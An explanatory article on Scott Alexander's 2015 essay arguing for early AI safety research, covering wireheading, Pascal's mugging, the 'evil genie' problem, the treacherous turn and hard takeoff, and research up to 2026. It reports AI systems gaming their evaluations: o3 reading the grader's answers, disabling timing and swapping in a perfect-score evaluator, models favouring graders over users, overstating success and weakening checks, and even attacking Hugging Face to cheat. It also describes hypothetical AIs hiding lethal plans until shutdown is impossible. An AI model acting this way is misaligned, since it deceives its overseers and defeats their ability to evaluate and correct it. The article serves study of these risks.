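# Scott Alexander's "No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work" (2015)

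## The essay and its five-claim argument

*No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work* is an essay Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 29 May 2015. He argues that research on making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe should begin at once, although experts then expected AI as capable as a person to be decades away. He builds the case from five short claims, of which three predict where AI will end up and two concern what people should do in the meantime.

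Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist. He does no AI research, and in 2015 he told a reader that his programming skills "could fit in a thimble". But he had followed the subject since about 2007, and people in the field read him. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, has an index entry for Slate Star Codex in his book *Human Compatible*, as Alexander pointed out when he reviewed it on the blog.

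The argument depends on three terms. Human-level AI can do roughly the range of intellectual work a person can do. Superintelligence, which Alexander calls "far-above-human-level AI" in his list of claims, is far above that level across nearly all intellectual tasks. Goal alignment, his name for the central problem, means giving an AI goals whose pursuit is good for people, which is different from giving it goals of the same form as ours. One reader explained the difference with Khan, the tyrant from *Star Trek*. A copy of Khan would also want to rule the world and crush all rivals, so the two men's goals would be completely opposed despite looking identical.

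### The field in 2015

The essay grew out of *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex post from earlier the same month. Several press articles had claimed that only outsiders such as Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates worried about superintelligence, while people who built AI did not. Alexander answered with a list of ten living researchers, including Russell, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, who had said that superintelligence might come soon, or might be dangerous, or both. He picked them because they had made strong statements, so the list shows that some prominent researchers held such views but can't be used to estimate how many did.

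Alexander's other finding, which matters more for the essay, was that the sceptics and the people worried about AI largely agreed. The sceptics argued that human-level AI was nowhere near and that calls to ban AI research were foolish, and the people worried about AI accepted both points. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and the most vocal sceptic, said that even a very unlikely and distant risk called for thought and precautionary measures. According to Alexander, both camps wanted a few bright people to start on the preliminary questions and wanted no panic. Krakovna (2015) repeated the parallel on 24 May in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Krakovna took this as a sign that there was less controversy than one might expect.

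Alexander acknowledged that serious differences remained over how soon to act. For example, David McAllester, a Chicago professor on his list, expected the first generally capable AI systems to be safe and to provide an excellent test bed for making later ones friendly. A reader of Slate Star Codex noted that this is a plan to build first and experiment afterwards, an approach the essay goes on to argue against.

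The field was tiny. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by a charity evaluator, put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford at about $1 million each. A couple of newer organisations worked on the same issues. Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on as research grants, five times the two institutes' combined annual budget. The subject also carried a stigma. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), Alexander relays the story of a postdoc who hid his interest in AI safety from his professor and later learned that the professor was hiding the same interest.

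### The five claims

A commenter on the earlier post challenged Alexander to give the short version of the case for taking AI risk seriously. His answer, slightly reworded, ran:

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, it will eventually create human-level AI.
2. Once it has, progress will continue and will eventually produce AI far above human level.
3. Such AI will eventually overpower humanity so thoroughly that our existence depends on its goals being aligned with ours.
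4. Research that people can do now will improve the chances of getting goal alignment right.
5. Since that research can start now, it probably should, because waiting for a clear and present need is unwise.

Alexander put more than 95% on each of the first three claims and around 50% on the last two. The first three figures are high because the claims set no dates. Each amounts to the claim that a trend that never stops moving in one direction eventually reaches the point it is heading toward.

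If claims 1 to 3 each have a probability of 95% and are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. Claims 2 and 3 each assume the previous step, so the same calculation works without independence if each 95% is conditional on the step before. Alexander does not say whether "around 50%" applies to each of the last two claims or to both together. If each has a 50% probability independently, the probability of the whole argument is 0.86 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 21%. If the two together have a 50% probability, it is about 43%. Both totals are slightly low because he placed the first three claims above 95%. They also depend on the condition built into claim 1, so someone who thought a civilisation-ending war almost certain this century could accept every number and still see little reason to act.

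### Why even odds are enough

Alexander is only about 50 percent confident in claims 4 and 5, but he argues that the stakes justify starting work now. Anyone who accepts claims 1 to 3 accepts that humanity faces extinction or worse unless it solves goal alignment. He doubts that the chance of making progress today is so low that even investigating the question would waste resources, and he asks what better use those resources have. The boxer Floyd Mayweather, he says, had just earned ten times as much from a single fight as everyone in history had spent on AI risk. That ratio is plausible as an order of magnitude, since press estimates put Mayweather's purse above $200 million, and two institutes with budgets of $1 million a year, plus Musk's gift, suggest a historical total in the low tens of millions.

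Alexander expected some readers to object that this was Pascal's Wager again. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that belief in God is the safe bet, however unlikely God's existence, because the penalty for being wrong is so great. A rule that multiplies probability by payoff can be dominated by tiny chances of enormous payoffs. A commenter on the earlier post had already raised this problem against AI risk, and the best reply there was that the probability is not tiny. It is between one in five and nearly one in two on Alexander's own figures. People will pay to watch for asteroids even though an impact is far less likely, and a reader of the essay suggested that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be reason enough.

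This answers the charge as readers usually make it, but a narrower version still holds. A donor or a young researcher should consider the chance that one more grant or one more career changes the outcome. Neither 21% nor 43% measures that chance, and Alexander doesn't estimate it. An extra person probably mattered much more in a field with two small institutes than in a crowded one, but that is a judgement about how neglected the field was and does not follow from the five claims.

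Alexander holds that work on AI risk is not only more deserving than a boxing match but as important as curing diseases, detecting asteroids and saving the environment. He grants that this stronger claim needs at least some argument that progress is possible so early, and he devotes most of the middle of the essay, including its three example problems, to making that argument.

### Objections to claims 1 to 3

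Alexander reported that nobody who responded to his short version seriously wanted to challenge the first three claims, but many Slate Star Codex readers did challenge them in the comments on the essay.

Several readers thought 95% absurdly high. One asked what "human-level" means when IBM's quiz-playing Watson or a chess computer beats people at one task and fails at most others. The same reader doubted that computing power must keep growing, arguing that physics may permit travel at 80% of the speed of light, but that does not mean anyone will ever do it. Another reader discussed the physical limits of computing. One published estimate puts the limit for a litre of ordinary matter at about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If engineers only ever reached a billionth of that, 10³¹, and the human brain, which also fills about a litre, performed a very generous 10²⁰, the machine would still be a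 hundred billion times faster. One second of its thought would correspond to about 3,170 years of a person's. This is good evidence that physics does not stop machines at the human level, so it supports claim 2. It supports claim 1 much less, since speed is no use until somebody finds the right algorithms.

Another complaint concerned the word "eventually". One critic said he would nearly accept the 95% figure if the claim allowed 300,000 years and perhaps an ecological crisis along the way, but he thought Alexander's side was really arguing for a takeover within a few decades of the first machine to score 200 on an IQ test. Another commenter argued that nuclear war or an undefeatable disease also becomes certain over a long enough period. Defenders replied that the 95% applies only to claims 1 to 3 as stated, none of which mentions decades. In the comments on his earlier post at Slate Star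 Codex, Alexander himself doubted that much would happen before 2050 and asked readers to return from the question of "when" to that of "whether". The survey he cited there gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, but Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, pointed out that the median was 2050 among the field's hundred most-cited authors.

The defenders read the text correctly, but claims without dates cannot show that 2015 was the right year to begin. The argument's urgency therefore rests entirely on claims 4 and 5, the two in which Alexander had the least confidence.

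Readers argued most persistently about claim 3. One objected that overpowering humanity involves a lot of luck and many problems that nobody can solve by thinking hard. Sceptics used California's water shortage as an example. They said it is easy to work out a solution but hard to take over the state government and enforce the solution against everyone who loses by it. Alexander replied that Caesar and Napoleon had taken over governments bigger than California's, and asked whether an AI would necessarily be dumber than Caesar. Sceptics answered that Caesar and Napoleon had armies and the love of their followers, and that nobody supposes Alan Turing could have done what they did. A former military officer added that he had been among the top cadets in the country but had failed in command because both his soldiers and his superiors hated him.

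The believers answered that "intelligence" here must include social and strategic skill. They argued that a machine that never tires could put the equivalent of years of study into making people like it, and could run many copies of itself. GiveWell considered the same doubt that August and allowed that intelligence well above the human level might bring only limited benefits, but thought this unlikely. The sceptics' strongest material point was that machines depend on people for power, spare parts and repairs until someone automates the whole supply chain. This affects how fast a takeover could happen, but it is a weaker reply to claim 3, which concerns what happens "eventually". The most persistent critic of that claim agreed "100%" that intelligent machines might seize critical infrastructure and kill a lot of people, maybe everyone, but he rejected the idea that this was nearly certain.

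Finally, some readers thought the danger was easy to avoid by building an AI that only answers questions, keeping it cut off from the world, and inspecting the record of its reasoning. They saw no reason for such a machine to want to escape. Others replied that more computing power would help it answer better, and that control over events would let it make the world easier to predict or ensure that it was only asked easy questions. The sceptics sensibly proposed asking for the best answer available in three days on 32 assigned processors, or for one that is 99% certain, and letting the machine stop there. Some also suggested that software has no goals of its own and will stop when told to. Alexander answered with the example of an AI ordered to make peace. It calculates that killing everyone is the surest method and foresees that its builder would order it to stop, so it hides the plan behind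 ordinary diplomacy until the order would come too late.

Alexander and the readers who proposed safeguards were partly describing different machines. Alexander's peace-making AI is an agent, a system that picks actions by their expected consequences. Limits on time and hardware do remove some of the reasons a system that only answers questions would have to seek more resources. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, had argued that developers might well build advanced non-agent AI first, and that this could considerably change the situation for anyone preparing for the risks. But somebody still has to work out which limits hold when the system is cleverer than the people setting them, and somebody else may build the unrestricted version because it is faster. By proposing safeguards, the readers were already doing a little of the research that Alexander calls possible in claim 4.

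### What Alexander asks for

Alexander's request was modest. He wanted "armchair work" on AI safety to start immediately, but said he would not put all of civilisation's resources into it. He had heard people in the field say that money was no longer the main bottleneck after Musk's gift. He doubted that publicity was one either, because he thought the typical person who watches a film about killer robots was probably doing more harm than good. He thought the field lacked intelligent people in philosophy, mathematics, AI and neuroscience who would work on the problem and encourage their colleagues to take it seriously.

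## The argument that useful research could already be done

Alexander gave only about even odds to claim 4, that research people can do now will improve the chances of goal alignment. The objection he took most seriously was that work on AI risk in 2015 could later look embarrassing. It came out of a long exchange with Slate Star Codex readers about illegal computer hacking, a big problem that nobody has fully solved. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box, out of reach of German spies.

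Alexander first answers "Maybe", then says the objection rests on a misunderstanding of his proposal. He wants early research to find out which problems affect broad classes of minds, whatever the details of their design. Nobody, he says, wants to write a program in 2015 that engineers could load into an AI of 2075 as an artificial conscience. He regards the early work as more philosophy than engineering, so it can start before the machine exists.

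The history of computer security supports this answer more than the joke about punch cards suggests. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, and later researchers used the same reasoning to show that no scanner can recognise every possible computer virus. In 1945 the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote a classified report proving that one kind of cipher, the one-time pad, is unbreakable however much computing power the attacker has. Turing's and Shannon's results still hold, but most of a security engineer's work today depends on details of networks and software that neither man could have foreseen.

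### The three example problems

Wireheading means that a mind takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. People with electrodes implanted for treatment or research in certain brain regions, notably the lateral hypothalamus, may press the stimulation button thousands of times an hour and fight anyone who tries to take it away. Alexander explains, in what he calls an oversimplification, that the brain represents reward as electrical activity in a few centres and does whatever increases it. Food and sex increase it in small bursts, but the electrode increases it much more, so pressing the button displaces everything else.

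His computer example is an evolutionary algorithm, which generates pieces of code semi-randomly, scores them with a "fitness function" and breeds the best ones. The resulting code broke into the fitness function and set its score absurdly high. Alexander described this from memory and could not find the source, so it illustrates the problem but is weak evidence for it.

Alexander then imagines a reinforcement learner, an AI that repeats whatever earns it reward, with the job of curing cancer. A weak one can raise its count of cures only by curing cancer, but a superintelligent one could find the module that keeps the count and set it to the largest number its memory can hold. Since more memory can hold a larger number, it would then turn everything else, including human civilisation, into computers. Alexander suggests that this might be the natural course for any sufficiently intelligent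 reinforcement learner. The last step assumes that the reward has no ceiling. With a ceiling, the machine would have less reason to expand, although it might still act to protect the number it had set.

The Pascal's Wager problem came up earlier as an objection to donors, but Alexander also treats it as a flaw in a machine. Suppose a hacker orders an AI to hand over a laboratory and threatens to torture 10²⁰ people if it refuses. The AI puts the chance that he can do this at one in 10¹⁵. The expected number of victims is 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵, or 100,000, so an AI that multiplies probability by harm would give in. If it lowers its estimate to one in 10²⁵, the hacker can threaten 10³⁰ people, and the expected number of victims is again 100,000. The AI is safe only if the probability it assigns falls at least as fast as the threat grows, which the rule doesn't guarantee.

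Most people dismiss Pascal's Wager even when they can't say what is wrong with it. Alexander expected that computers wouldn't unless someone designed them to. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because a smarter machine only multiplies the probability by the payoff more accurately. Alexander also thought that most quick fixes open loopholes elsewhere, and that a couple of dozen similar paradoxes might each need a separate solution.

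Alexander's last example is the "evil genie", a machine that does what people say instead of what they mean. One case is the AI that makes peace by killing everyone. Another is a robot that takes Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics literally. The law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm, so the robot would have to take over the government and ban cigarettes, or lock everyone in a perfectly safe stasis field forever. Alexander challenges the reader to write a better version and thinks nobody can, unless the robot is already willing to do what we mean. He grants that an AI may be smart enough to understand what we mean, but says its makers would have to program in the desire to act on that understanding "from the ground up".

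We also don't always know what we mean. People disagree about how to weigh safety against freedom in everything from gun control to bans on oversized soft drinks. An AI that can't handle such disputes might end world hunger by killing the hungry, or might refuse to develop better crops because the pesticide could kill an insect. Alexander says utilitarianism comes closest to something a computer could use, but it runs into paradoxes and would need a numerical weight for everything in the world.

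### Finding a problem and solving it

Alexander draws four lessons from these examples:

1. Some basic problems affect broad classes of minds, such as all reinforcement learners or all minds that decide by formal mathematics. He would find it extraordinary if future AIs used neither.
2. These problems are not obvious to most people, including people with a little knowledge of the field.
3. Somebody has thought of them anyway.
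4. They suggest research that can begin at once. For example, why do people resist Pascal's Wager, and could a computer copy the pattern of their choices? Why can a person understand wireheading and feel no urge to try it? How could anyone state human ethics formally enough to put into a computer?

He supports the last lesson with an analogy. Nobody can build a spaceship that travels at even half the speed of light. But physicists already know that relativity is the main obstacle to travelling faster than light, and they have an idea for getting around it: the Alcubierre drive, a hypothetical engine that would contract space in front of a ship and expand it behind. If engineers build near-light-speed ships in 2100 and the fate of the Earth depends on having faster-than-light ships by 2120, they will be glad not to spend half of those twenty years debating basic physics.

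The relativity analogy doesn't fully support Alexander's argument. Engineers can learn from relativity what obstacles they face, but no one is close to building an Alcubierre drive. Einstein also wasn't working on spaceships, so the example is better evidence for funding basic physics than for funding research aimed at a distant danger. Alexander calls the question of whether early safety research is possible "silly", because people have already done some. But the research he cites has mostly succeeded in finding problems, and he admits that the few answers so far are at a much lower technical level than the big questions. Claim 4 requires more, since a correctly described problem may stay unsolved until engineers can experiment on the machines that have it. The later history of the three problems is a better test of that claim.

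### Wireheading and reward hacking since 2015

Reward hacking covers any case in which an AI scores well by exploiting a flaw in how people grade it. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat wireheading as the special case in which the system tampers with the measurement itself. The remedy for ordinary reward hacking is a better description of the task, but wireheading calls for a design in which the system can't reach its own reward.

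Africa and Ting turned Alexander's argument into a short proof. They assume that rewards run from 0 to 1, that tampering is always possible and always yields 1, and that honest work yields at most *r*, which is less than 1. A system that works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible ends up with at least 1 − *r* less reward than a system that tampers from the start. If honest work yields at most 0.8, each honest step reduces the system's reward by at least 0.2, however much weight it gives to the future. The result depends mostly on the assumption that the system can always tamper.

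The experimenters then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on classifying film reviews, doing single-digit sums and summarising news stories. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. In another, it graded itself but an external measure set the reward, and in a control condition it gave no grade. When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy, which the experimenters measured by overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20.

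Part of the grade inflation was overconfidence. On summaries, self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. Mistral also kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so wireheading did not always replace the task. The experiment shows that ordinary training will teach models to exploit control over their reward if the designers leave it available to them, but it doesn't show that models seek out such control.

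Larger models have cheated without any such invitation. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, reports the clearest cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the grading software for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled the step the grader used to measure the true running time. On another task, o3 replaced the evaluator with one that always gave a perfect score, which is almost the same as the story Alexander couldn't find a source for.

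METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, its broad set of software tasks. The rate was about 30% on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suspects the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function. People who attempted METR's tasks were paid for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

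Although o3 tampered with the measurement in METR's tests, this was not necessarily wireheading, because the tests gave the model no reward. METR explains the tampering as a habit carried over from training, where cheating earned reward. A model can have that habit without seeking the reward signal for its own sake, which is what Alexander's cancer-curing AI does. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for MIRI, describes an experiment that bears more directly on whether o3 seeks reward for its own sake. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to hold particular beliefs about what its users, its developers and its grader preferred. When human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on.

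Reinforcement learning seems to be an important cause, as Alexander's first lesson suggests. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its users don't want. In one, a customer service agent can send its rating link to friendly customers and withhold it from rude ones. In another, an email assistant can steer its user away from a message recommending a better assistant. Every leading model they tested took such opportunities at least some of the time in most of the settings.

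The same researchers compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later model cheated more in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, perhaps because so much of the training is on coding problems. Forbidding the exploit, or letting the model give up on an impossible task, reduced the cheating substantially but did not end it.

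Cases from 2026 are more elaborate. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In July, OpenAI models launched cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. MIRI has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous and has an interest in such examples, but Rogero also includes contrary findings, such as that more capable models did less reward hacking on the SpecBench benchmark. Rogero knows of no remedy that keeps working as models improve.

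Early theorists deserve some credit. Africa and Ting build on theoretical papers about wireheading from 2011 and 2016, and their experiment supports the general remedy of keeping a system's evaluations separate from its reward. The methods METR favours for today's models, such as reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts and fixing each loophole in the scoring code as it turns up, owe much less to philosophy. Nobody could have worked out those details in 2015. METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

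### Tiny probabilities since 2015

Philosophers have since stated the Pascal's Wager problem more precisely, and it now looks harder than Alexander supposed. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. This raises the expected value from 1 year to 9.99 years, so the swap looks worthwhile. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², which raises the expected value to about 99.8 years. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by 0.1%. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of giving 10 to the power of 50,000 years of life.

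Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for valuing such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory gives up any sure thing, no matter how good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough prize.
- A timid theory at some point refuses an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
- A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

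The proof follows the devil's trades. If every trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements always leads to something better than the starting point, then the last ticket must be better than the first. That conclusion is recklessness, and avoiding it means rejecting at least one of the trades or the assumption about series of improvements.

An engineer might cap the value that an AI can assign to any outcome. With a suitable cap, the hacker's threat stops working, because 10³⁰ victims count for hardly more than 10²⁰. This is a timid solution, and Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible for many goods and harms. Extra years of suffering, for instance, don't seem to get less bad as they accumulate. Dividing the AI's confidence among several moral theories doesn't avoid the problem either. If the AI handles moral uncertainty by expected utility, and prefers an option whenever some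 of its theories rank it higher and none ranks it lower, then any confidence in one reckless theory makes the AI reckless.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that are certain to save one life, or on research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson says the research is better, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

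Wilkinson's most striking argument concerns ancient Egypt. Suppose someone prefers a safe option to a long shot, but the total value under either option includes the value of whatever happened in ancient Egypt, which the choice can't affect and the person is unsure about. If that uncertainty is spread widely enough, the long shot gives at least as good a chance as the safe option of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some. Even a very weak principle of rational choice then requires taking the long shot. So the person has to switch because of doubts about Egypt, while knowing that any discovery that settled those doubts would make them switch back. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism and concludes that "the cure is worse than the disease".

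Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the argument against two later critics. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, look for a solution within standard decision theory. They adapt the old objection that Pascal ignored other possible gods, and say that someone facing an incredible offer should also consider other possible muggers. After decades of work, engineers still have no agreed fix, but they have a much better idea of the drawbacks of each proposed fix. Alexander hoped for a solution that would leave everyday reasoning intact, but the trilemma suggests that any such solution will have a serious drawback.

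The problem has also been less pressing than he expected, because today's leading AI systems do not make decisions purely by calculating expected value. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) concludes that language models pick up human shortcuts for handling risk as they learn human language. If so, the models acquired from their training text some of the resistance that Alexander thought engineers would have to build in.

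This caution may not go very deep. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, yet people will pay only a small amount to play. In the main test, 26 of the models also made finite bids, with a median of $10. But when the researchers stopped the game after 20 tosses, 26 models tracked the expected value of $21. The shorter game removes the largest prizes, so a sensible player should never pay more for it than for the full game. The models seem to have learned what a cautious answer to a famous puzzle looks like, but they followed the expected value when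 it was easy to calculate. Huang and colleagues did not test threats like the hacker's.

### Language models and the evil genie

Stuart Russell worked on the genie problem before language models became prominent. In a Slate Star Codex review of *Human Compatible*, Alexander explained Russell's proposal that an AI should treat orders as evidence of what a person wants, rather than as the goal itself. If its owner asks for paperclips, the AI judges it very likely that she wants it to use the metal rod in front of it and very unlikely that she wants it to use the whole world, and it asks when it is unsure. If it starts turning her dog into paperclips and she lunges for the off switch, it takes this as a sign that it has misunderstood her and lets her switch it off.

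The same change deals with one form of wireheading. A robot that seeks the words "thank you" might threaten its owner until she repeats them a million times. Russell's robot treats thanks as a sign that it has done what she wanted, so it gains nothing by forcing her to say it. It is hard to choose which preferences the robot should consider possible. If a woman values paperclips at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays, the robot can't learn this unless it considers such a pattern possible, but if it considers every conceivable pattern, it can't learn anything general. Russell admitted that no working AI could yet solve this.

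Language models instead learned to understand people through training on huge amounts of human writing. They largely grasp what an ordinary request leaves unsaid, and nobody had to write a formal definition of "cure cancer" for them to know that killing the patients doesn't count. Critics of the early warnings can fairly say that people in 2015 worried about machines taking requests too literally, when the machines that were actually built have a good sense of what people mean. Defenders can reply that Alexander expected an AI might understand us, but worried about whether it would want to act on that understanding.

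The defenders are right about what Alexander wrote, but the critics have a point about the research he recommended. He wanted a statement of human ethics "formal enough to stick into a computer", and he thought an AI's willingness to do what we mean would have to be programmed in from the start. Developers have made a lot of progress without any such statement by training models on text and human feedback, so someone who had spent the years after 2015 looking for one would have had little to offer them.

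That leaves the question of whether the models do what they know people want. After o3 produced its plan to copy the grader's answer, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and in ten out of ten trials o3 answered "no". METR then tried adding instructions to a different task, with 20 runs for each version. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
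|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to stick to the approach the task's author had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request, with "reward hack" in place of "cheat" | 70% |
| A statement that the work will help Alzheimer's researchers, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

These figures show that plain requests had little effect, but the gap between 70% and 95% is only five runs, too few to show that asking for the intended method backfired. METR says o3 may have seen some tasks as a game in which finding loopholes is part of the challenge, and on some tasks o3 consistently judged that its cheating was what the user wanted. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a one-week course project, gives some reason for hope. In its tests, o3 at first cheated in all ten runs, and clearer instructions didn't help, but an instruction with more detail about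 the situation reduced the number to three in ten.

Such behaviour also occurs outside tests. Rogero cites the research group Transluce, which studied real coding sessions and found that models often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. This is a much milder failure than a machine killing everyone to bring peace, but it fits Alexander's distinction between understanding what people mean and being willing to do it.

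Understanding language helps less when people haven't settled what they mean. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems for measuring reward hacking, includes nine with ambiguous instructions. For some of these, the tests accept only one arbitrary choice among several answers that fit the instructions, or contradict the instructions. Models cheated much more often on the ambiguous problems, and it is debatable what they should have done. A programmer can fix a faulty test, but nobody can settle the balance between safety and freedom that way, and a model would not find an agreed answer even if it read everything written about gun control.

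## The three reasons not to leave the work until later

Alexander argues in claim 5 that if useful research on goal alignment was possible in 2015, it should not have been left to later researchers, even though they would have more advanced AI to study. He gives three reasons: the treacherous turn, hard takeoff and ordinary time constraints. He presents them separately, but a treacherous turn is much more dangerous if the takeoff is fast.

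### The treacherous turn

Later researchers will understand AI better, but Alexander worries that what they learn could mislead them. A design that behaves well up to human-level intelligence may fail above it, and he thinks tests on weaker machines can't reveal this without help from theory. He describes two ways this failure could happen but doesn't distinguish between them.

One reason is that some flaws stay hidden until a mind is intelligent enough to exploit them. Animals had hundreds of millions of years to evolve a defence against heroin, which affects rats much as it affects people. None did, because pure heroin did not exist until people learned to make it. The vulnerability was harmless until a species could do chemistry. Similarly, Alexander expected that a reinforcement learner might work well at the level of a dog and then of a person, but take control of its own reward signal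 once it was intelligent enough to do so.

The other is the treacherous turn, a term from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute. It describes a machine for which good behaviour is the best plan only while people can switch it off. An ordinary person who wants to bring peace might do best to become Secretary-General of the United Nations and learn to negotiate, but someone with a few thousand nuclear weapons has other options. Similarly, an AI told to cure cancer would develop medicines while people could stop it, since they would support that work. Once they could no longer stop it, killing everyone would end cancer more effectively.

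The difference affects how to design tests. If a flaw is hidden only because a system is too weak to exploit it, testers can expose it early by giving the system the means. Rats can't make heroin, for example, but laboratory rats will take it, so an experimenter could learn about addiction without waiting for a cleverer animal. Africa and Ting's experiment, in which small language models set their own reward, worked on the same principle. Somebody still has to think of the test, and theory helps with that. But when a machine behaves well strategically, it passes the test on purpose, so a pass reveals little. Testers would have to convince the machine that nobody could stop it and then see what it did.

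David McAllester wanted to use early general AI as a test bed, but he also thought that machines able to design better versions of themselves would be extremely dangerous. Alexander quoted him on Slate Star Codex as saying that an era of safe, not too intelligent AI would give people time to think about the more dangerous eras to follow. Alexander objects that lessons from the safe era may not carry over. That is a serious problem if machines go straight from too weak to misbehave to too strong to stop. But a machine that improves gradually should spend some time able to cheat but not to get away with it. McAllester's plan works only if that period is long enough for researchers to learn from it.

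Enough time has passed to reveal some flaws. Alexander thought that even a human-level AI might be unable to hack its own reward mechanism, and said he couldn't hack a robot's if it were in front of him. But METR caught o3 replacing the program that was grading it. Reward hacking appeared earlier and more openly than Alexander expected, which favours McAllester. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that models now often suspect they are being tested. McAllester's test bed is reliable only if the machines can't tell a test from real use, or behave the same way in both.

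### From human level to far above it

Alexander borrows his second reason from Nathan Taylor of the blog Praxtime, who thought that most arguments about AI risk were really about how fast AI will advance. In a soft takeoff, AI goes from below human level to far above it over many decades, while a hard takeoff takes days to months.

Alexander's account of a hard takeoff starts with an AI as capable as a person. Connecting it to a calculator lets it do arithmetic instantly, and connecting it to Wikipedia gives it an encyclopaedia's worth of knowledge. A few more gigabytes of storage give it a photographic memory, and a few more processors make it a hundred times faster, so it can solve a problem in about fifteen minutes that takes a person a whole day. It then studies computer science, reading textbooks in seconds, and improves its own algorithms. The improved version finds further improvements,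 until the process either levels off or produces a superintelligence. If it doesn't level off, nobody will have time to test the first human-level AI thoroughly before it becomes superintelligent.

One Slate Star Codex reader doubted that adding processing power would achieve this. A faster human brain would still reason from emotion, fall back on familiar thoughts and bend the facts to fit what it wanted to believe. Such shortcuts work well at one level of intelligence but become obstacles at the next. The reader expected engineers to run into seven or eight such obstacles each time they scaled up a machine.

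Most experts also thought a very fast takeoff was unlikely. When Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI researchers, the median respondent saw a 10% chance that AI would greatly surpass human level within two years of reaching it. Among leading researchers the median was 5%. A 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Alexander discussed on Slate Star Codex, also had a median of 10%. Yet about 40% of respondents to the later survey thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion" was more likely than not to be broadly correct. Alexander couldn't explain why respondents agreed so much more with the phrase than with a description of what it meant.

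The early steps in Alexander's account happened in a different order. Language models had encyclopaedic knowledge and great speed well before they could do everything a person can, so these advantages can't cause a sudden leap when AI reaches the human level. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander says AI is in a sense already "smart" enough for most knowledge work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, but that it has other limitations. A hard takeoff therefore now depends on self-improvement.

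### Two hundred eyes

Alexander adds an argument that he had not seen anyone else make. Suppose that any species with 200 eyes would dominate the world forever, but 199 eyes were no better than two. Evolving the first eye would be the hard part, and adding more would be easy. A 200-eyed animal might still take eons to appear, because extra eyes would waste energy until there were 200 of them, and natural selection would eliminate them before then.

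He suggests that intelligence may be similar. The hard part was evolving the rat's brain, and the human brain is mostly a scaled-up version. The human brain took so long to appear because big brains use a lot of energy and bring little benefit until their owners can invent technology. Computers have no metabolism, so the first AI as clever as a rat might contain most of the discoveries needed for human-level AI and superintelligence.

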